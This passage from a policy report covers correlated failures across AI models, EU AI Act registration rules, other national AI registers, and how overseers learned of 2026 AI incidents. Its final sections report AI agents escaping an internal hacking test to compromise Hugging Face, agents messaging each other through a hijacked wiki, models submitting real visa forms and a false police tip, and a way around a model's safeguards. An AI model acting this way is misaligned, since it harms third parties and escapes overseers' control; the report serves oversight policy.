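Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was that estimate minus the outcome, counted as one for "yes" and zero for "no". The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, where zero means unrelated and one means perfectly aligned. Spiro quotes a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis on the 414 questions that showed no sign of this and found almost the same average correlation.

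The method inflates these correlations, so they are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they appear. Both errors in a pair include the same outcome, so an event that nobody could have predicted pushes both in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared only a lack of knowledge. A better sign of a common flaw is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. All three models are now old.

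### Programs written from one specification

The best-known experiment on joint failure is still Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of N-version programming, a method in which several people write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. The versions often failed together, and later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in geometry.

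*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding tools, using 23 models in total, wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases, and 27 of those 48 programs never failed on the million random inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

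Using a different coding tool or language did less to prevent shared failures than one might hope. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of the 52 from the same tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 from different tools (55%). The most common mistake was again in geometry. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

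Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which every program's author had read. No list of models would have revealed this shared source. At a utility, the equivalent might be a badly worded equipment manual that several vendors' assistants misread. This supports including the field for outside data sources in a register.

Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. The study used one specification and only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so the exact numbers would change in a repeat.

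*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. A majority vote of three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%. These gains were only 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were 27% for three programs and 24% for five.

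The experiment also gives a rough ranking of features. Mixing models raised the benefit of three-way voting from 27% to 44% of the maximum possible, while mixing languages raised it from 37% to 44% and mixing prompt styles from 41% to 44%. If the same holds for products, recording which model a product uses would add more to a register than recording how the vendor words its instructions.

Joint failure was also more common on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Operators most need a second opinion in unusual conditions, so two different tools may give less protection in an emergency than their everyday record suggests.

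Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had taken the same mistaken shortcut. Similarly, if utilities described different symptoms of the same fault in their incident reports, an overseer who searched for matching symptoms could mistake them for separate faults.

The stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, which seems to conflict with the exam studies. However, the tasks and measures differ. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, and they counted two programs as failing together if both failed the same test, whatever the programs produced. Kim and colleagues looked for the same wrong answer. It would be risky for an overseer to assume that newer models are becoming either more alike or less alike.

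### Failures across a whole group

Most of these studies compare models two at a time, but a sector may use dozens. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions. Every model got the same 17 questions wrong (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.1%. Chen proves that this kind of gap is always possible, because two groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail at once.

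The 17 questions are weak evidence, and Chen's range for the true rate is 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong on that question, and Chen had already found that an earlier automatic grader mis-scored some models. In a smaller group of 15 models, errors correlated slightly more within a developer's model family than between families (0.53 versus 0.46 on mixed subjects, and 0.40 versus 0.38 on harder questions).

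A small fall in correlation may make little practical difference. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. When they read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the models, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

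If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors adds 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the total to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and reducing each checker's error rate to 15% lowers the total to 6.8%. An overseer would therefore want to know how accurate a backup tool is as well as who made it. Adding more checkers also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

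### Predicting joint failure from behaviour

Labels such as the developer's name are a weak guide to joint failure, so some researchers have tried to predict it from models' outputs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended questions and compared them by meaning and by how much space a file compressor saved when storing them together. A compressor can store two texts together in less space if they are built in similar ways. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this effect that came only from the length of the answers and the characters in them.

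They then checked which pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On all ten, pairs that differed more on the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. After controlling for the compression measure, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers, so two models may seem different to a reader and still make the same mistakes.

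The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22, and it halved when the researchers used a better measure of meaning. Even so, groups of five models chosen for their diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method needs only a sample of each model's answers, so an overseer could use it without a developer's help.

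Past test results may be a better predictor. *FailureScope* (2026) describes an experiment that held out one model at a time and predicted its failures from the model that behaved most similarly. The predictions scored 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of models. The method depends on having enough comparable test results. A version using several similar models did very well on six commercial models with plenty of test data, but scored 0.51 on an older open model with little.

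Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that independence is a property of a pair of systems and must be measured on the pair. Two vendors with separate owners and staff may still share components or have trained on the same public data. For a system that checks another's work, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which it misses the other system's faults by the rate at which it misses faults from an unrelated source. A ratio above one means that the two systems share blind spots. A utility could calculate this ratio before relying on one AI tool to check another.

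### Weaknesses inherited from a common teacher

Shared weaknesses also matter in deliberate attacks, where a single method might work against many products. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to defeat every model in a group. They were interested in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (the teacher).

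In a group of eight models from five developers, it took an average of 5.4 different attacks to defeat all eight. That number fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Testing one model at a time would have missed much of the change. In a group of ten small models, the group's resistance fell by 15%, while the average model's own resistance fell by about 5%.

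The main comparison is with the same models before training, so some of the decline may come from extra training of any kind. The search may also have missed more efficient attacks, in which case the true numbers are lower.

Distillation is hard to trace from a product's name. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention public versions of five developers' open models that had been trained further on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. A utility using one of these versions might correctly enter the original open model in a register without knowing about the teacher model. If the developer of each base model keeps a separate record of its ancestry, that record should name the teachers too. Such a record would not help with a version that an anonymous volunteer altered, so the register also needs to list the exact version and its source.

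### Test results as a register field

The experiments support including a field for the base model in registers, mainly because programs from the same model failed together most. But they also suggest that an overseer shouldn't assume operators with a different base model are safe. In the hypothetical case of 60 operators, the overseer should still question the 36 that did not use the suspect model, though less urgently.

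Question-by-question test results could help to rank those 36. Total scores would not, since two models that each get 90 questions out of 100 right may have missed the same ten or different ones. Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish results for each question for a similar reason, and their own analysis depended on a leaderboard that did so. A register could link to such results for each version of each base model. The developer or a testing body would supply them, so a small water company would have nothing to fill in.

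During an incident, the most useful test would probably be to run the input that caused the fault on other AI systems. If the overseer knows which other products are in use, it can ask their providers to do this and report the answers, perhaps within hours. The results would be more relevant than old exam results and would reflect any changes to hosted models since their last test. The test would require a copy of the original input and enough of the surrounding data to reproduce the situation.

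When nobody knows the right answer, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking a model about both halves of a contradictory pair, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. An overseer could test two utilities' tools with pairs such as "the breaker is open" and "the breaker is closed". The check misses any mistake that both tools make consistently, for example if both report that an open breaker is closed.

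Good test results are weak evidence that a product has no rare faults. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests, which is how the faulty programs in the study by Ron and colleagues passed their screening. Overseers should therefore use test results to decide which operators to ask first, not to rule any out.

### From benchmarks to control rooms

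None of these experiments took place in a control room, and nearly all tested language models. CISA notes that the AI closest to physical equipment is usually a small predictive model. Such models may each be trained on one plant's sensor data, which could make their errors less alike. Alternatively, a vendor may supply the same pre-trained model to every customer. The experiments don't show which is more common or how often such models fail together.

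The researchers also tested models mostly without the instructions, filters, documents and connections that turn them into products. These additions could make two products built on one model behave differently, or cause the same error in products built on different models, as the ambiguous missile specification did.

The percentages also don't measure how often utilities' tools will fail together in service. Benchmark designers choose questions that produce enough errors to study. Nogueira and colleagues, for example, started with 1,651 problems and dropped 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy. On an ordinary day, two utilities' tools would also see different inputs at different times, so a shared weakness might show up at only one of them. A storm or cyberattack that hits a whole region would be closer to the experiments, in which every model faces the same difficult question at once.

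Finally, an exam doesn't include an operator, who in a control room may notice that the advice is wrong or accept it because time is short. Two utilities with the same faulty tool could therefore have very different outcomes, depending on their staff and on whether the tool can act without approval. To judge which utility is in more danger, an overseer would need to know about these arrangements as well as the model.

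## What existing AI registers ask for and what they contain

The EU has the most detailed legal rules on registering AI systems. Article 71 of the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for a database of high-risk systems, and Annex VIII lists what companies and public bodies must enter in it. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database, the public will be able to read most of it, but only certain authorities will see entries from security-sensitive areas.

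The EU AI Act requires providers to register only systems meant for the uses listed in its Annex III, which include recruitment, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts, is not included in the EU database even when it counts as high-risk.

### The form for providers

Section A of Annex VIII, which is for providers of high-risk systems, has 13 items in the text as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Annex VIII*).

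Items 1 to 3 are the names and contact details of the provider, anyone who files on its behalf, and its authorised representative, if it has one. An overseer could use them to reach the company that made a suspect product, but the provider doesn't have to name a contact who is available at night.

Item 4, the most useful for tracing, is the system's trade name and any other unambiguous reference that makes the system identifiable and traceable. The provider chooses the reference, so one company might enter a version number and another a product number that has covered every version since launch. With only the product number, an overseer could find the product but not the version.

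Item 5 covers the system's intended purpose and the components and functions it supports. This partly shows what depends on the system, but only for the product as its maker designed it. An entry might show that a tool supports voltage control, but it would not show that a particular utility uses the tool at three substations, or that one of them supplies a hospital.

Item 6 is a "basic and concise" description of the system's data and operating logic. A provider could name its base model here, but doesn't have to.

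Item 7 records whether the product is on the market or in service, no longer either, or recalled. Knowing about a recall would be valuable to an overseer in another country. But the item gives one status for the whole product and no date, so an overseer investigating an event last spring could not tell whether a product now off the market was still on sale then.

Items 8 and 9 concern the certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to check products. The Commission's questions and answers mention certificates for only one Annex III use, biometric systems, so these items will probably be blank for most other Annex III systems.

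Item 10 lists the member states where the system is available. It is the only item relevant to who else is exposed, and an overseer could use it to identify which national authorities to warn.

Items 11 to 13 are the provider's signed declaration that the system complies with the Act, the instructions for use, and an optional web address. The instructions may be the most informative part of the entry, because Article 13 of the Act requires them to cover known limitations, human oversight and maintenance. But an overseer can't search them like a database field. To find every product with a given host or base model, it would have to read all the instructions, which might not mention either.

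With only Section A entries, the overseer in the invented case of 60 operators could identify the three faulty products from the incident reports and phone their vendors for customer lists. That would save time, but the entries would not show that the products shared a base model.

The form also has no field for a system's history. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but they need not preserve the information an update replaces. Under one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should also register any substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that planned for regular model updates from the start might therefore never have to register one.

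### Deployers and exempted systems

Section C, for deployers, covers the deployer's name and contact details, the person filing on the deployer's behalf, the web address of the provider's entry, and summaries of the fundamental rights assessment and the data protection assessment.

The web address is the annex's most useful feature for an overseer. It links a user to a product without anyone retyping the product's name, so an overseer could find every registered user of a product by collecting the entries with the same address. If all deployers had to file Section C, the database would show who else had the product, but not which version or at which sites.

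Few deployers have to file it, however. The European Commission's *Article 49*, the text of the Act's registration rules, limits the duty to public authorities, EU bodies and those acting on their behalf, and excludes infrastructure systems. So neither a private electricity company nor a publicly owned water company has to register its use of a high-risk control system in the EU database.

Section B is for systems that serve an Annex III use but that the provider considers not to be high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. It covers the provider, the system's name, reference, purpose and status, and the legal ground for the exemption. The original text, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, also included a short summary of the provider's reasoning and the list of member states. The European Union deleted both in July 2026 to cut compliance costs.

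Losing the summary may do little harm, since authorities can still request the full assessment behind an exemption. Losing the list of countries is worse for incident work, because an overseer will no longer be able to tell from a Section B entry where the product is sold. Article 49 also still refers to the deleted item in its rules for police and border systems.

### Infrastructure systems go elsewhere

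Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 49 keeps these systems out of the EU database. Instead, a single sentence in paragraph 5 requires member states to have them registered at national level.

Article 49(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who must register, what they must provide, or who may read the register. The three sections of Annex VIII apply only to other paragraphs of Article 49. One country could therefore require registrants to list base models, hosts and sites while another required only a product name.

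Under the Act, providers of high-risk AI for policing, migration and border control register in a secure section of the EU database, which only the Commission and designated national authorities can open. They leave out the description of the system's logic and the certificate details, but still file the traceable reference, the functions supported, the status and the countries. The EU did not use this central, confidential section for infrastructure systems.

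Whatever the merits of secrecy, national registration can make it hard to trace one product across countries. A vendor that sells the same control-room product in 12 countries may end up with 12 entries under 12 numbers, in forms that don't match. An overseer in one of those countries would have no common list in which to look up the other 11 entries.

Paragraph 2 of Article 49 requires exempted systems to be registered in the EU database. It makes no exception for infrastructure, and the July 2026 amendment did not add one. Oddly, the maker of a high-risk system for a water network therefore registers it nationally, while the maker of a system for the same network that it considers less risky must register it in the public EU database. The European Commission originally proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, but Pinsent Masons,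 another law firm, reports that the Parliament and Council kept it.

This oddity will probably affect few products. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that the exemption will rarely apply to safety components. A fire alarm controller, for example, directly helps prevent damage and injury, so its provider could not claim that it performs only a minor task.

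A much larger group of systems will appear in neither register because they are not safety components. This group includes most of the everyday uses that prompted New York's order, such as outage modelling. An amendment adopted in July 2026 narrowed the definition of a safety component, which may enlarge the group. It also moved industrial machinery into a category of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly, so AI built into a machine at a pumping station may be missing too. These gaps matter to overseers because a corrupted data source or a faulty base model can reach a utility through a maintenance assistant as easily as through a protection system.

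### When registration starts

On paper, the duty to register has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Section 5 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which the EU did not postpone. In July 2026 the EU did postpone the main rules, in Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Henning's *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026) suggested that companies might still have had to register by August 2026. They would have had nowhere to do so, since the Commission does not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027. A company could also argue that it has no high-risk system to register, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which does not yet apply. The realistic start date is therefore 2 December 2027. Bayern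 Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) also gives the end of 2027 for the specific duties on electricity, gas, heating and water networks.

Many older systems will never have to register, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, this exemption covers a type and model, not just the units already sold. If a vendor sells a control-room product to one utility in November 2027, it can sell the same product to 50 more in 2029 without registering it.

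Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of the exemption, and for other systems the exemption ends if the design changes significantly. There will probably be disputes over whether a new base model in an otherwise unchanged product counts as such a change. For several years, the registers will therefore cover new products much better than the ones utilities already have.

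### The first national registers

In its questions and answers, the Commission tells providers of infrastructure systems to contact their national authorities about registration. In June 2026, according to the news site Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that the Act requires. In the others, a provider may not know whom to contact.

Finland planned a register early. A 2025 draft of the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi*, a bill to amend the law on supervising AI systems, would require notifying the authorities of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. Each market surveillance authority would handle the notifications for its own sector. The law firm Bird & Bird expected the register to be in place by 2 August 2026. Slides that Laitinen (2025) prepared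 at the economy ministry that December showed the bill delayed until spring 2026 and its effective date as uncertain.

One advantage of dividing registers by sector is that each authority already knows the companies it supervises. The division would work less well when a power network and a water company use the same product. Each authority might hold one entry and see nothing unusual, unless the authorities agreed on common identifiers and searched one another's lists.

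Germany passed its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), in July 2026. Its provisions on authorities, powers, support for innovation and fines do not set up a national register. They make the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority for AI unless the law names another, as it does for finance. The agency also regulates Germany's electricity and gas networks, so its staff could in principle link a faulty AI product to the network operators that use it.

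The German law requires authorities to tell one another about findings that could matter to the others' work, and allows them to exchange trade secrets where this is strictly necessary for their tasks. If the financial supervisor learned that a vendor's product was faulty, it could tell the Federal Network Agency, but neither would have a list of the product's other users.

### Joining incident reports to entries

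Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The Commission's draft template for these reports has a field for the system's EU database number, which would be the easiest way to match a report to a register entry. Infrastructure systems that are only in a national register have no such number, so the field will be empty for them.

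The simplest remedy would be for every national register to issue its own numbers, each starting with a country code, and for the Commission to accept them in the same field. Otherwise an overseer would have to match records by trade name and whatever references the providers chose. The ambiguous company names in Cen and colleagues' search suggest that this could be slow and unreliable.

Even if an incident report perfectly matched a register entry, the overseer could confirm which product failed but might not learn who else had the same software version. The report should include the version, but the register entry might not.

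Reports may also go to different authorities. The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for AI systems built on a base model developed by the provider or by another company in its corporate group. National authorities remain responsible for infrastructure systems.

Suppose a model developer sells a recruitment tool and a control-room assistant built on the same model, and a faulty update affects both. The recruitment tool's serious incidents would go to the AI Office and the assistant's to the national authority. The AI Office must then pass on the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country with the affected utility. Since the EU database has no field for the base model, neither authority could find the connection by looking up the two products.

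Some incidents may not produce an AI Act report. If other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 limits the provider's AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. A grid operator that builds its own AI tool is that tool's provider, and it might report a power cut only under cybersecurity rules. Unless the cybersecurity report form also has a field for the register number, the overseer who receives it would have no direct way to find the tool's register entry.

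Outside the EU, there are often no incident reports to read alongside a register. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

### Registers in other countries

Other governments already have working registers, though they built them for different purposes. American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. British public bodies fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and Dutch ones publish entries in an online Algorithm Register. Canada opened a register of federal AI systems in November 2025.

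China's filing system, which dates from 2022, is unusual because it applies to private companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires companies to file the algorithms behind online services that can influence public opinion. Companies must report changes within ten working days, much sooner than a yearly inventory would record them.

| Register | Who files | Details that help with tracing | Main limit in an infrastructure incident |
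|---|---|---|---|
| EU database (not yet open) | Providers; deployers only if they are public bodies | Provider, traceable reference, status, countries | High-risk infrastructure systems are in national registers instead |
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies | Agency, stage of development, safeguards | Omits private and municipal utilities |
| UK transparency records | Public bodies | Supplier, model name, model version | Covers mainly tools that affect decisions about the public or deal with it directly |
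| Dutch Algorithm Register | Government bodies | Supplier, status, start and end dates | Omits private operators |
| Canadian AI register | Federal institutions | Whether a vendor built the system, status | Omits provincial, municipal and private utilities |
| Chinese algorithm filings | Companies that run online services | Provider, type of algorithm, filing number | Covers online services, not industrial control |

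Together, these registers include several details that the EU form lacks. British bodies give the name and version of each model in a tool, and Dutch bodies give the dates when an algorithm's use began and ended. An overseer could combine such details to work out who was running which system when a fault occurred.

China's arrangements come closest to linking products to their base models. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration announced that generative AI apps must display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. An official who learned of a flaw in one of these models could look for apps that display its number. This suggests that vendors can disclose their base model in a standard form without great difficulty. The evidence is weaker for infrastructure, where the vendor may be foreign and may regard its choice of model as a trade secret.

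None of these registers covers private infrastructure operators. New York's order does, including their ordinary tools, but it requires less detail about each system. An overseer would ideally have New York's coverage and the British level of detail about models.

### What the entries contain

A good form can still produce a poor register if people leave it blank. The best evidence on this comes from the US inventory. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilt it in August 2026 from the government's data file. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 41 agencies.

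Only 1,040 of the 3,611 entries, less than a third, are marked as deployed. A further 1,479 are in pre-deployment, 440 are pilots and 314 are retired. The retired entries could be useful, since a fault may come to light after an agency has stopped using the system.

The four stages account for 3,273 of the 3,611 entries, leaving 338, or about 9%, without one of them. Some of these entries may leave the stage blank, and others may word it differently. In an incident, an official would have to ask the agencies whether those systems were running.

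The largest gaps concern the 445 systems that agencies classed as "high-impact", a label that brings eight duties, including testing, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. For each duty, the entries for about 71% of these systems (317 or 318) give no answer. Continuing monitoring was in place for 40 systems and in progress for 87, and the other 318 had no recorded answer. A human failsafe was in place for 37 systems and in progress for 81, agencies replied that it did not apply to ten, and 317 had no recorded answer.

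The near-identical totals suggest that the same systems lack answers throughout, rather than that agencies skipped occasional questions. No single agency could account for all the blanks, because even the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact systems, has only 215. AI Analytics also converted the agencies' own wording into standard categories, and errors in that conversion could have added to the blanks.

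AI Analytics records a blank as "not stated" because a blank doesn't mean that the agency neglected the duty. But in an emergency, an unanswered question about a failsafe is almost as unhelpful to an overseer as a "no", since either way someone has to phone the agency to find out.

Agencies also withheld the details of 24 systems, 15 of them at NASA, mostly citing the law or the risk of disclosure. These entries are still better than none, because an overseer with the right legal powers can ask about a system it knows exists.

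Unregistered systems are harder to count because someone has to find them by another route. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2024 by asking 70 central government organisations what AI they used. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register. Registration was not a legal duty at the time, and some of the systems were experiments or minor office tools, so the figure doesn't predict how a compulsory register would perform. But an overseer searching the register for users of a faulty product would probably have missed nearly all of them.

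The British government announced in February 2024 that its transparency standard would become mandatory for central departments, but a parliamentary committee found that only 33 records were online by January 2025.

These audits check whether fields are empty and systems are missing, but not whether the completed answers are correct. AI Analytics points out that every value in the US inventory is an agency's description of its own systems. Cen and colleagues' comparison of sample entries with their sources is closer to what a register of critical systems would need. Auditors could visit a sample of utilities, list the AI tools they find there, and count how many have entries with the right supplier and version.

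### A register in an emergency

The EU database could not have helped in any incident so far because it isn't open yet. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, OpenAI itself informed the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). A database of products on the market would probably not have revealed the incident, because the models were in an internal evaluation.

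Suppose a federal cyber agency learned in December 2026 that attackers had corrupted a document-reading tool that several departments use. The 2025 edition of the American inventory would be about a year old. An official could search its descriptions for similar tools, set aside the retired ones, and list the agencies to call. The search would miss systems that agencies began using during 2026, unless an earlier plan or pilot had already put them in the inventory.

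The official would also need to know whom to call. The government's file has a column of agency contact addresses, but AI Analytics removed it from the public copy because most of the addresses belonged to named federal scientists. That is a reasonable way to protect their privacy, but in an emergency, an overseer with only the public copy would first have to find contact details.

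## How overseers learned of recent AI incidents

In several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, nobody outside the developer knew which system was responsible until the developer told overseers. Most of these systems were still being tested, so a register of deployed systems would not have listed them. A smaller number of incidents involved products already in use, which a register could have listed.

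### The agents in Hugging Face's systems

In the week of 13 July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intruder in part of its systems through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company told law enforcement agencies and disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. It knew by then that autonomous AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered them or who was running them.

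Hugging Face reconstructed the rest in hours instead of days by using AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. An overseer's investigators could face the same problem with commercial models.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, having escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's later technical report describes how it found out. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity linked to the test, but staff did not connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account on an outside storage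 service. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been in contact for three days before they realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

A register of deployed systems would not have shortened the investigation. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial product. An overseer who had correctly guessed GPT-5.6 Sol and looked it up in the register would have found a list of customers who had nothing to do with the intrusion. The companies traced the intrusion by matching identifiers that both had kept. *Improving Frontier AI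 Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that governments require more reliable "agent attribution", which would make it easier to tell whose agent took an action.

OpenAI had a warning on 4 July, about a week before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, when their activity overloaded an internal server at OpenAI and caused an outage. Willison (2026) reconstructed the events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a conference talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI revoked the credentials involved and fixed the flaw. If the law had required reports of near misses, an overseer might have asked OpenAI to pause its tests, but only if the overseer had recognized the outage's significance sooner than OpenAI did.

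*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the intrusion insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews covered the case in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Fischer and Presta point out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm such as death, injury, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Herbosch considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

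### Other tests that reached real systems

Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October. The State Department said that it had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised its systems.

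An incomplete online form probably looks much the same whether a person or a program submitted it, so the department had little chance of tracing these forms to an AI model. Even a register that covered models under test would probably not have helped, because staff would have had no reason to consult it.

An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run. According to Fischer and Presta,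 Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

These delays have different remedies. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what its model had done, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened it by days rather than months. Better monitoring would have shortened it more. In Australia, OpenAI already knew, so a deadline would have eliminated most of the month's delay.

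A register could help with the public inbox. It already needs to list an emergency contact for each operator, and it could also list one at each overseer for developers to use.

In some cases, outsiders can't tell how long it took overseers to learn of an incident. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a European Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when.

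### Failures and withdrawals of deployed products

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it had to disable both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). A person close to Anthropic said it had 90 minutes to comply (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

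Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, including the Treasury Secretary, about the research. Anthropic disputed the severity of the finding and said that other public models had the same ability. A water company that found a comparable flaw would probably not have such direct access to the government.

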